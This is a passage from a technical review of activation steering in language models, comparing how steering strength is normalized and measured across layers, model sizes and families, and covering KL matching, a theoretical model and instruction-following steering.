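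The researchers set the strength as a fraction of each layer's mean norm and tested eight values from 0.05 to 0.5 at all 28 layers, giving 224 configurations. In each configuration, the model continued five calm and five stormy passages in both steering directions, producing 4,480 texts in total. A probe, which is a linear model trained here on the artist's ratings, used the language model's activations to estimate how stormy each text was. A second language model rated each text's coherence from 1 to 5.

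Normalization made it possible to use the same eight values at every layer, for a total of 224 configurations. Equal fractions did not produce equal effects, and the results depended heavily on the layer. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence was also worst there. Some configurations produced text so broken that the judge declined to rate it.

The effect also depended on the starting text and the direction of steering. Turning a calm passage stormy was easier than calming a stormy one, even though the researchers tested the same strengths in both directions. A fraction of the norm measures the relative size of the steering vector, not how readily the model continues the style it has just read.

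The researchers discarded configurations with an average coherence of 2.5 or less and kept eight that covered the range from calm to storm. Those eight averaged 3.5, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own prose, so even the chosen settings noticeably reduced coherence.

They then tried two ways of using the eight configurations to follow the rise and fall of the storm in the book. The simpler method picked the configuration whose test result was closest to the desired intensity. The other, which they call adaptive steering, generated a passage with each configuration and kept the one that the probe scored closest to the target. The rank correlation with the target was 0.80 for the simpler method and 0.96 for adaptive steering. The second figure is biased upward because the same probe selected and scored the passages. But when the artist rated a sample of passages without knowing the context,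 the correlation for adaptive steering was still 0.88.

Choosing among finished passages therefore corrected errors that even a careful search had left, but it did less for quality. A judge found problems such as incoherence or a drifting story in 65% of passages with the simpler method, 58% with adaptive steering, and 50% without steering. The researchers also built a vector to steer away from such problems, but the text got worse as they increased its strength. They settled on gentle settings, and leaving the vector on all the time made no measurable difference.

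## Comparing model sizes: raw and normalized strength in Qwen3

Using the same steering coefficient in every model is a poor test of whether larger models are easier to steer, because the same coefficient can push one model harder than another. In August 2026, Wu, Zhao and Chen (not the group behind AxBench) examined how much the answer depends on such choices. They steered 17 models from five developers, but their main comparison uses five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

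### Measuring whether a concept steers

The final version of the experiment uses 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or Einstein and Shakespeare. To build a vector for a concept, the researchers averaged the model's activations over three to eight sentences about it, in English and Chinese, and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. Some of the sentences describe the concept without naming it ("the city where the Eiffel Tower stands"), so the vector should depend less on a single word.

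They then added the vector while the model read neutral prompts of the form "My favourite … is". For each concept they had a short list of target words T, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", and a list of control words C for the other concept in the pair. The score is the change that steering causes in

log p(T) − log p(C)

Subtracting the control removes any effect that the two concepts share. Suppose steering toward Paris raises the probability of the Paris words from 1% to 8%, but also raises that of the Tokyo words from 1% to 4%. Much of the increase for Paris may come from steering making city words more likely in general. The score is log(8/4), or 0.69. Each one-point increase in the score multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.7.

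A concept passes if its own vector raises the score, the other concept's vector lowers it, and random directions don't raise it. The random directions test whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues report the share of concepts that pass but rely more on the average score. The two measures can rank models differently. Gemma-2-27B has the second-highest average score of the 17 models but the second-lowest pass rate.

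### The apparent rise in raw units

Judged by a simpler method alone, steerability seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues added the raw vector with the same coefficient and at the same relative depth in every model, and measured only the probability of the target's first token, without a control. The gain increased with each larger model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

But the same coefficient steered each model with a different relative strength, because the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that longer raw vectors disturbed Gemma-2-2B's predictions on unrelated prompts more, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The vectors were built for different concepts and ranged in length from 2.4 to 149.

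Activation norms vary far more between model families than the Qwen3 ratios do. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports mean norms, halfway through each model, of 267 for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.4 for Mistral-7B.

This is a good reason to distrust the comparison in raw units, but it doesn't explain the steady rise in the steering effect. In the Qwen3 models, the ratio of vector length to activation norm rises and falls with no clean dependence on model size. If only relative strength mattered, the steering effect should have risen and fallen too.

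The way the effect was measured could have contributed, because a change in probability depends on the starting value. Adding 2 to a word's log-odds raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 10% to 45%. If larger models already gave the target words a higher probability, the same increase in log-odds would look more effective in them. The experiments don't isolate this possible mechanism.

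### A normalized setting that did not transfer

Wu and colleagues then rescaled every vector to length one, set the strength as a fraction of the activation norm, and used the score with its controls. They first applied one setting to all five models: a layer two-thirds of the way up and a strength equal to the full norm. Later, they chose the layer and strength separately for each model. The table shows both sets of results:

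| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, same setting for all | Pass rate, setting chosen per model | Average score, setting chosen per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

When all five models use the same setting, the pass rates are erratic and could be misread as showing that steering collapses in larger models. They are also noisy. Every rate is a multiple of one-eighth, which matches the eight concepts in the initial version of the experiment, so the models passed on 4, 7, 2, 4 and 2 concepts. If all five had the same true pass rate, differences this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

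A strength equal to the full norm is also extreme. Since the raw vectors measured 0.12 to 0.27 of the norm, this strength is 3.7 to 8.3 times the model's average difference between text about the concept and neutral text. The equivalent figure in *FearCaut-Qwen* was about seven. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the Paris vector at 0.2 of the norm added a view of the Eiffel Tower to an ordinary story. At 0.35, the model wrote "Parisian" over and over. The score can still be high at such strengths, because it measures only the probability of certain words and not whether the text makes sense.

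As the strength increased, the score rose and then fell, and the peak came at different strengths in different models. The score also depended heavily on the layer, and two-thirds of the way up was too early for all five models. Differences in the best strength and the small number of concepts seem to explain the erratic pass rates better than the layer, which Wu and colleagues mainly blame. A layer that is too early in every model should lower all the pass rates, but it is less clear why it would make them erratic.

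### Choosing the layer and strength on held-out concepts

To avoid picking the operating point by hand, the researchers searched a grid of three depths (40%, 60% and 80% of the way up the model) and five strengths (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the norm). They divided the 24 concepts into four groups. For each model, they chose the best of the 15 operating points on three groups and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. The best of 15 noisy results is usually best partly by luck, and testing on the same concepts would count that luck as steerability.

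Steering then worked at every model size, with 17 to 24 of the 24 concepts passing. An operating point chosen on some concepts therefore usually worked for others in the same model, although the size of the effect varied between concepts. In the 8B model, the average score was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas.

The best relative depth also carried over between models, with all five models doing best at 80%. That was the deepest option in the grid, but in a separate test that went to 90%, the best layer was also at around 80%. The best strength carried over less well, so someone moving a setting between model sizes in this experiment could have kept the relative depth but would have needed to retune the fraction of the norm.

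However, late layers may have worked best because the effect was measured by word probabilities. A vector added at a late layer can raise a word's probability directly, without much further processing. Billa also measured word probabilities and found that a vector for turning London into Paris worked at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B but did nothing at layer 13. The refusal and sycophancy vectors in Llama 2, which target broader behavior, worked best at about 40% of the model's depth.

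To test for a trend, Wu and colleagues fitted a line to the scores. The slope was +0.31 points per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). The largest model is about 4.5 doublings above the smallest, so the line rises by only 1.4 points over the whole range, while the score drops by 10.3 points between the 1.7B and 4B models. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no significant trend, but note that the interval doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

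That conclusion is probably too precise. The interval comes from resampling the concepts, so it shows how much the slope might change with different concepts in the same five models. But Qwen trained each model separately, and the models may differ for reasons unrelated to size. An ordinary regression on the five average scores in the table gives nearly the same slope, 0.30, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. With so few models, the data are compatible with either a steep rise or a steep fall. Adding more concepts would do little to settle which, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the models.

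The results for larger models are also inconclusive. Qwen3-32B scored only 4.9, but for models with 24 billion parameters or more, the researchers searched a coarser grid that started at a strength of 0.5. If the 32B model worked best at 0.25, the search would have missed it. Scores also vary a lot between model families at similar sizes. Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, they range from 7.0 for Ministral-8B to 21.0 for Gemma-2-9B.

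### Which correction removed the trend?

The simple method and the improved one differ in three ways: the measure, the units, and how the researchers chose the layer and strength. To separate these, Wu and colleagues kept the controlled score fixed and tried all four combinations of the other two choices, on the same five models and 24 concepts. The table adds the simple method for comparison:

| Measure | Units | Layer and strength | Trend with size |
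|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | Raw | Fixed | Rises at every step |
| First-token probability | The other three combinations | | Not tested |
| Controlled score | Raw | Fixed | +0.22 per doubling (−0.02 to +0.62) |
| Controlled score | Raw | Chosen on held-out concepts | Not significant |
| Controlled score | Normalized | Fixed | Not significant |
| Controlled score | Normalized | Chosen on held-out concepts | +0.31 per doubling (−2.87 to +4.05) |

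None of the four combinations shows a significant trend, even the one with raw units and a fixed operating point, so raw units alone weren't enough to produce the apparent law. Changing the measure alone made the trend insignificant, though the interval barely includes zero.

Wu and colleagues also say that correcting any one of the three choices removes the upward trend, but their experiment supports this only for the measure. To test it for units, they would have needed to normalize the strength while still measuring first-token probability at a fixed operating point. The upward trend might have remained.

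The last row is also hard to interpret. Its slope matches the main analysis to two decimal places, but its interval is about eight times as wide. The researchers attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by about 40% at most, so something else probably changed. With an interval this wide, the analysis would miss even a large trend.

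The study establishes that raw coefficients aren't comparable across the Qwen3 models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that equal fractions of the norm affect the models equally strongly. The held-out results can't show this because they use each model's own best strength.

### Other claims about model size

A study of 512 concepts published in *Science* found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). This comes close to claiming that steerability emerges with scale, which Wu and colleagues write that the steering literature doesn't claim. An early version of the study, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), added unit-length vectors at every layer, with a coefficient that varied by concept and model but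 wasn't tied to the activation norm. Choosing a separate coefficient for each concept and model avoids the worst problem with raw units, as long as the search covers a wide enough range. But newer, larger models may be more steerable because of better training, not size.

Billa also reports an increase with model size, in five Pythia models from EleutherAI. The average gain in the target word's probability was 3.4 times as large in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) as in the smallest (160 million). In order of size, the gains were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037. The second-smallest model did slightly better than the largest, so nearly all of the increase comes from the smallest model's low gain. Like the simple method in Qwen3, this experiment used raw vectors and measured the target's probability without subtracting a control.

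Other researchers have found that steering weakens with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied contrastive activation addition to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. They tried every layer and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse. With x for billions of parameters, they summarize the peak effect as

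y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so almost all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The formula has three constants fitted to only three models, so it could match almost any three declining values, and its fit is weak evidence for a scaling law.

Ali and colleagues also used raw units. They rescaled the vector at each layer to the average length of the differences between paired examples, but didn't divide by the activation norm. If those differences were smaller relative to the norm in the larger models, the larger models were steered less strongly. The paper doesn't report the ratio, so this is a guess. Ali and colleagues suspect instead that a larger model's additional layers weaken the vector's effect, and they suggest trying longer vectors next.

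An experiment on Llama 3 shows how a fixed multiplier could produce such a decline. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda et al., 2025), which Ali also worked on, tested multipliers from −10 to 10 on raw vectors. Positive steering strengthened the intended behavior up to a multiplier of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. The peak effect was the same, and the 70B curve looked like a stretched version of the 8B curve. The larger model would therefore seem harder to steer at a multiplier of 1 but easier at 5, where the smaller model would already be past its useful range. With the best multiplier for each, they would seem equally steerable.

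The simplest explanation is that each unit of the multiplier was a weaker push, relative to the norm, in the larger model, but this is probably incomplete. A weaker push should have done less damage, yet at a multiplier of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 70B model's MMLU score was 8.4% below normal, while the 8B model's was 3.7% above.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, also found that a smaller model steered better. The 7B version of OLMo 2 consistently gave better results than the 32B version across four ways of building vectors. They didn't scale the strengths to the norm either, so the total push could have differed between the two models. It could also have differed because they steered every layer in their main experiments, and larger models usually have more layers over which the additions build up.

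Larger models may also resist steering in a way that no choice of units would correct. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoder features to push models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did this 3.8% of the time, more often than smaller Llama and Gemma models. This is too rare to explain much of the decline in Llama 2. Multiple-choice answers and word probabilities also wouldn't detect it, because the recovery only happens partway through a longer answer.

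## Equal relative strength across four models: behavior gained and capability lost

The Qwen3 experiments didn't show whether equal fractions of the norm have equal effects on behavior and reduce capability equally. Raj comes closer to testing this, using vectors from contrastive activation addition in four chat models of similar size: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The seven behaviors are those from the Llama 2 experiments, such as sycophancy and refusal. Raj steers with a multiplier a, but also reports

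relative strength = |a|·m/N

where m is the common length of the vectors at a layer and N is the layer's mean activation norm. If N includes first tokens with massive activations, the result is too low for ordinary tokens, possibly by a different amount in each model.

### Choosing a multiplier within a budget

Raj first chose a layer for each behavior based only on the size of the behavioral change. This involved scanning every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 to find a starting point, then testing nine layers around it with multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Raj picked the layer with the largest combined gain in both steering directions.

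With the layer fixed, Raj chose the multiplier that changed the behavior most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied separately to MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). To be cautious, Raj compared the limit with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each change in accuracy. If no multiplier qualified, the model stayed unsteered. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them.

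| Budget | Nonzero multipliers chosen, out of 56 | Passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioral gains were nearly as large on new questions as during selection, with the probability of the intended answer changing by an average of 12.4 and 12.5 points, respectively, across the 109 distinct settings. Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the accuracy tests, which 15 of the 24 settings failed.

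Some of those failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change reaches down to about −1 point. A harmless setting could therefore easily fail, especially since it has to pass three benchmarks.

The gains also depend on the format of the test. When the models wrote free-form answers, steering raised or lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering toward refusal didn't increase refusals, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. Llama 3.1 sometimes didn't finish its answer, although the settings had met the 3-point budget.

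### Relative strength and language-modeling loss

Raj also measured how much the settings chosen under the 3-point budget worsened the models' predictions of Wikipedia text, which had played no part in the selection. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 6.6% on average. The increase in the underlying loss closely followed relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over all 56 settings:

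| Model | Depth of chosen layers | Mean behavioral gain, all budgets | Loss and relative strength: rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35–42% | 0.168 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39–52% | 0.088 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 42–48% | 0.163 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63–70% | 0.081 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| All four | 35–70% | 0.124 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

This shows that relative strength is a useful warning of damage, but it is weaker evidence that dividing by the norm helps, because at a single layer the settings rank in the same order by relative strength as by the multiplier. In Mistral, six of the seven behaviors used layer 13, so the correlation there would be nearly the same without normalization. Only the pooled correlation compares models, and calculating it for the raw multiplier too would show how much normalization adds.

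The linear correlations suggest that the same relative strength reduces capability by different amounts in different models. The points lie closer to a straight line within each model than when the models are pooled. Different slopes across models would produce this pattern, but so could a few settings with very large losses.

Mathematical reasoning declined more than performance on the protected benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, and its rank correlation with relative strength was only 0.57. Each test used 64 problems, so noise probably lowered the correlation.

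### Do the chosen strengths cluster?

If the norm fraction were enough to transfer a setting, the same budget should lead to similar relative strengths in all four models. The experiment could test this only roughly, because the search allowed four nonzero multiplier sizes. Each layer therefore had only four possible relative strengths, and the second was twice the first. The chosen strengths could differ by a full step between models with nearly identical limits, or match between models with quite different limits.

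The chosen strengths may have differed between models, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlation between relative strength and loss is 0.82 when the four models are pooled, compared with an average of 0.73 within each model. Pooling shouldn't raise the correlation if every model had the same spread of relative strengths. It could if some models were steered more strongly overall and lost more as a result, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

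Raj concludes that reporting relative strength doesn't remove the need to choose settings for each model. Qwen's best layers were much deeper than those of the other three models, which alone would justify that conclusion. The gains were also about twice as large in Llama 2 and Mistral as in the other two models.

### The same strength at seven depths

A second experiment held relative strength at 0.20 and varied the depth across seven values from 25% to 75%. At each depth, Raj steered with each behavior's vector in turn and measured the other six behaviors. The 42 pairs of behaviors, seven depths and four models gave 1,176 measurements.

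The average size of the effect peaked at about 3.6 percentage points near 42% depth and was between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. The same fraction of the norm was therefore two to six times as effective there as at the other depths. The claim by Xenos and colleagues that a given fraction means the same everywhere is true of the vector's relative length, but not of its effect on the model.

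The experiment measured side effects on other behaviors, so the intended effects might vary differently with depth. They probably peak at a similar depth in the three 32-layer models, where the selection procedure chose layer 13, at 42% depth, for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behavior. Qwen's chosen layers were much later, and an average over four models could hide a different curve for Qwen. Raj also rebuilt the vectors at each layer, so some of the variation could come from differences in their quality.

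Other effects appear later in the network. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from questions about whether an action was taboo, normal or expected. When the answer letters were reassigned, the vectors still pushed more toward the old letter than toward the intended meaning. With vectors of equal length, this letter effect appeared mainly in the later layers tested. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so the effect probably grew even as relative strength fell.

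### Directions of equal length

Relative strength does not depend on the vector's direction. To test how much direction matters, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with 20 random vectors of the same length at the same layer. A second control used vectors built from the original examples with randomly swapped labels, and a third used random vectors scaled to change the model's output as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors' mean gain was 0.124.

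| Control | Mean gain from control vectors | Settings where the real vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Swapped labels, same length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random direction, same change in output | 0.003 | 84% |

The means understate the effects of random vectors because effects in opposite directions cancel out. The last column avoids this problem, although a percentile estimated from 20 vectors is rough.

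The vectors from swapped labels were the hardest control to beat, probably because they can keep part of the original direction. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) made 320 such vectors for a sycophancy experiment in Qwen3-14B, and a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Some of the controls in Raj's experiment may also have pointed partly along the real vector.

Even within one vector, most of the length can be irrelevant to the measured effect. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of their vectors that most directly affected the choice between answer letters. This part contained 15.4% of the squared norm, so it was 39% as long as the full vector, but it kept 96.3% of the effect on that choice. The full vector had about 2.5 times the relative strength for almost the same effect.

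### Steering at the size of natural changes

Researchers can compare a steering vector's size with that of the change the model itself makes when it performs a task, instead of with the whole activation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested steering at that size. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

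They then tried to restore the task by steering the last token of the shuffled prompt. Their function vectors, built from the average outputs of a few attention heads, worked well at full size. But the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen2.5-7B, and 26 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect.

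The table gives effects as a share of a reference, in which the researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every later layer:

| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
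| Natural difference, stretched to full length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's vector, full length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, full length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Llama responded only to the intended vector, so length alone wasn't enough. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the intended one, and even a random direction had some effect. Vectors of equal length could therefore have very different effects, and how much the exact direction mattered depended on the model and task.

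The layer and token were probably a poor place for a natural-sized change, which makes the failure at natural length less surprising. Inserting the correct prompt's own activation at that one layer didn't work either. The function vectors also came from attention heads in later layers than the ones they were added to. In the Llama 2 experiments, by contrast, adding roughly the average difference between two behaviors changed many answers, although that steering covered every token after the prompt.

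The full-length vectors were also extreme as a fraction of the activation norm. If the norm in Llama is close to the layer number, as Louapre found for the chat version, a vector of length 20 at layer 8 has a relative strength of about 2.5. The natural difference has a length of 0.78, about a tenth of the norm. Such a large addition was probably tolerable because only a single token was steered, as with the anger vector in GPT-2 XL.

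Shih and colleagues also added vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. The early layers apparently hadn't turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, so the vector itself still had to be present. Dilution by later layers would matter more when the effect depends on the vector this way.

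### Matching the change in output

Researchers can also measure strength by how much steering changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the unsteered probability of each possible next token and q is the steered one, it is

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

summed over all tokens. It is zero when steering changes nothing, and grows as the predictions move apart.

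Luo and colleagues argue that this makes a fairer comparison between directions than equal length. For a small coefficient a on a unit vector u,

KL ≈ ½·a²·(uᵀFu)

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to a small push in each direction. If the predictions are four times as sensitive to one direction as to another by this measure, half the coefficient produces the same KL. Equal lengths would disturb the model four times as much along the first direction.

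They matched 960 control vectors to a KL of about 0.1 in Qwen3-14B and compared them with a vector against sycophancy. Random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Since a random direction is as likely as its opposite, this average probably reflects a general response to disturbance. Raj's random vectors averaged almost no gain, perhaps because that experiment counted steering both toward and away from each behavior, which would largely cancel a general drift.

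At equal KL, the effect still depended strongly on the vector's direction, but vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one produced 73% of its effect. Reversing the real vector reversed the effect. These figures come from one behavior at one layer, so the relationship between cosine and effect may differ for other behaviors or layers.

Matching KL takes more computation than measuring a norm. One pass over some text gives the norm at every layer, while KL matching requires a separate search for each vector, with repeated runs at different coefficients. Raj did this for 20 random vectors at each of 109 settings, using 48 prompts about other behaviors. The search came within 10% of the target for 94.7% of the vectors overall, but only 82% of those in Mistral.

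The result also depends on the prompts and on how many output tokens the researchers compare. Luo and colleagues used 16 tokens, which could miss damage that builds up over a long answer. They warn against extrapolating from one KL value to another, because the behavioral effect didn't grow at a constant rate.

Equal KL also doesn't produce equal effects across models. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues matched two vectors to the same KL range in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for continuing English text in French raised its target score by 12.5 in Qwen and 1.2 in DeepSeek. A vector for less toxic text raised its score by 1.1 in Qwen and 2.7 in DeepSeek. Different tokenizers and layers complicate the comparison, but a single conversion factor between the models couldn't explain why Qwen responded more to one vector and DeepSeek to the other.

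A matched KL also does not show what the vector has changed. When Luo and colleagues tested the sycophancy vectors on new facts, support for the correct answer rose in all four tests when the user was wrong, but fell in three of them when the user was right, which suggests a general tendency to disagree.

### What theory predicts as strength grows

The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues helps explain why neither equal length nor equal KL guarantees an equal gain. They assume that concepts are non-overlapping sets of words and that each context contains words from only one concept. They also assume that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, and replace the transformer with one freely chosen vector per context followed by a linear output layer. They acknowledge that real concepts and contexts are messier.

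Under these assumptions, steering with a multiplier a changes the probability of a token z to

p(z)·e^(a·M(z)), divided by the sum of this quantity over all tokens

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the positive examples minus its average in the negative ones. Suppose M is 2 for every word of the target concept and 0 for all other words. The concept's total probability then follows an S-shaped curve, and its position depends on the starting probability:

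| Multiplier | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 7% | 65% |
| 2 | 36% | 93% |
| 3 | 80% | 99% |

A multiplier of 1 adds 6 points in one context and 45 in the other, and rescaling by the activation norm wouldn't remove that difference.

For small multipliers, the rise in prediction error is ½·a² times the variance of M(z) under the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. In this simplified model, the rise in error is exactly the KL divergence between unsteered and steered predictions, so the result has the same form as Luo and colleagues' formula. Two vectors of equal length can differ in this variance, and would then raise the error by different amounts.

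The quadratic rise can't continue indefinitely in a real transformer, because at very large multipliers the prompt stops mattering and the prediction error levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if the code steers every token, the next-token scores at these multipliers approach the normalized steering vector multiplied by the output matrix. This result requires the normalization step but not the assumptions about concepts. In tests with a multiplier of 200, the most likely next words for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

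Real models don't always follow the S-shaped curve. For some layers and concepts, punctuation became the most likely next token over part of the range of strengths, and the text degenerated before the concept appeared reliably. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that best brings out the concept while keeping prediction error within a limit. The second step is similar to Raj's procedure but uses prediction error instead of benchmark accuracy.

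## Setting a target projection: instruction steering and activation capping

A target projection fixes where an activation ends up along the steering direction, so the amount added depends on where it starts. Researchers can measure a suitable target from examples of the behavior they want.

### Standard deviations as a unit of strength

An early method took the unit of strength from data, though not yet the end point. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA models more truthful by steering attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention sublayer. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe in LLaMA-7B was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, adding

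α·σ·θ

to each head's output. Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.2 at one head and 2 at another, an α of 5 adds 1 unit and 10 units respectively. This can be a more relevant scale than the norm, because a long activation may still vary very little along the direction that matters.

But σ doesn't determine how many standard deviations to add. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing α, so they tried a range of values and advised users to tune it by trial and error. In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, steering raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering also made answers less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment". The best α depends on how a user weighs truthfulness against helpfulness, so it can't be computed from activations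 alone. The method also adds the same shift to every token's activation, even one that is already far along θ.

### A target for each instruction

For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues used the target-projection rule from the first section. With z̄ for the target, the mean projection over inputs that contain the instruction, the coefficient is

c = z̄ − h·u

It is negative for an activation already beyond z̄, which therefore moves back.

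It is unclear how often they recalculated c. They define it for the activation at a given token position, but in their limitations they describe the steering weight as fixed throughout generation. Recalculating c at every token would give all tokens the same projection. If they calculated it once per input, only the token used for the calculation would be guaranteed to reach the target, and every other token's projection would shift by the same amount. Either way, they measured z̄ at the last input token but steered every position, and later tokens may normally have different projections.

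The researchers tested the rule on instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The 163 test prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lowercase or in German. Without the instruction in the prompt, the models complied about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%, a significant improvement in all four models. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time. Steering noticeably helped two of them, but the gain was statistically significant only in Phi-3.

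The experiment shows that a coefficient calculated from data can change behavior without tuning, although steering with a target of 30% compliance would be a poor substitute for writing the instruction out. Quality, which GPT-4o scored by answering yes-or-no questions about each response, fell modestly on average, about as much as when the researchers added the instruction as text.

With this rule, the researchers still had to search for the best layer, which varied even within a model. For lowercase text, it was layer 18 in Phi-3 without the written instruction and layer 30 with it; in Mistral, it was layer 18 without it and layer 6 with it. They rejected any layer that produced an output a small language model could predict suspiciously well, a sign of repetition. If no remaining layer helped on validation prompts, they did not steer the model.

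That happened for nearly every model when the instruction was to put a title in double angle brackets or to answer with one of three fixed phrases. Steering sometimes produced strings such as "<<<<" instead. The target came from the point where the model is about to start writing, so it may have been unsuitable for most of the response. Holding later tokens at that target could lead the model to keep opening a title.

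### Instructions that needed a search

When the instruction was to include a particular word, the calculated coefficient was sometimes too small to affect the output, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suggest this happened because they averaged over all inputs with the instruction, including ones where the model would not have followed it. The strength of the instruction's signal also varies with how well the word fits the request.

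They therefore tried four fixed weights near or above the average calculated value. The table compares the weights they chose with those averages:

| Task | Model and layer | Average calculated weight | Chosen weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include a word | Phi-3, layer 26 | 42 | 40 | 0.95 |
| Include a word | Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 74 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Exclude a word | Phi-3, layer 28 | 52 | −100 | −1.9 |
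| Exclude a word | Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 55 | −120 | −2.2 |

In the word-inclusion task, the chosen weights were close to the averages, so the calculated weight was probably too weak only for certain words or prompts.

Excluding a word was harder because the data contained no usable target. Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word often made that word more likely. The researchers instead subtracted the vector for including the word, and the best weights were about twice the natural size and at the edge of the range they searched. In a separate test on Phi-3 with weights down to −150, stronger steering excluded the word more reliably but gradually reduced quality, so the weight still has to be chosen by hand.

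They also set the weights for response length by hand. In one example, Phi-3 wrote a movie plot of 324 words without steering, 81 words at a weight of 20 and 23 words at 40. They then used a weight of 20 to help the model stay within limits of one to five sentences. Compliance improved at all five limits, but a single weight can't match the amount of steering to each limit.

Format steering vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models also worked in the corresponding base models, and in the 2B base model they worked better than its own vectors. The base and instruction-tuned models have the same architecture and similar weights, so this is weak evidence that a direction, let alone a target, would transfer to another model family.

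### Activation capping

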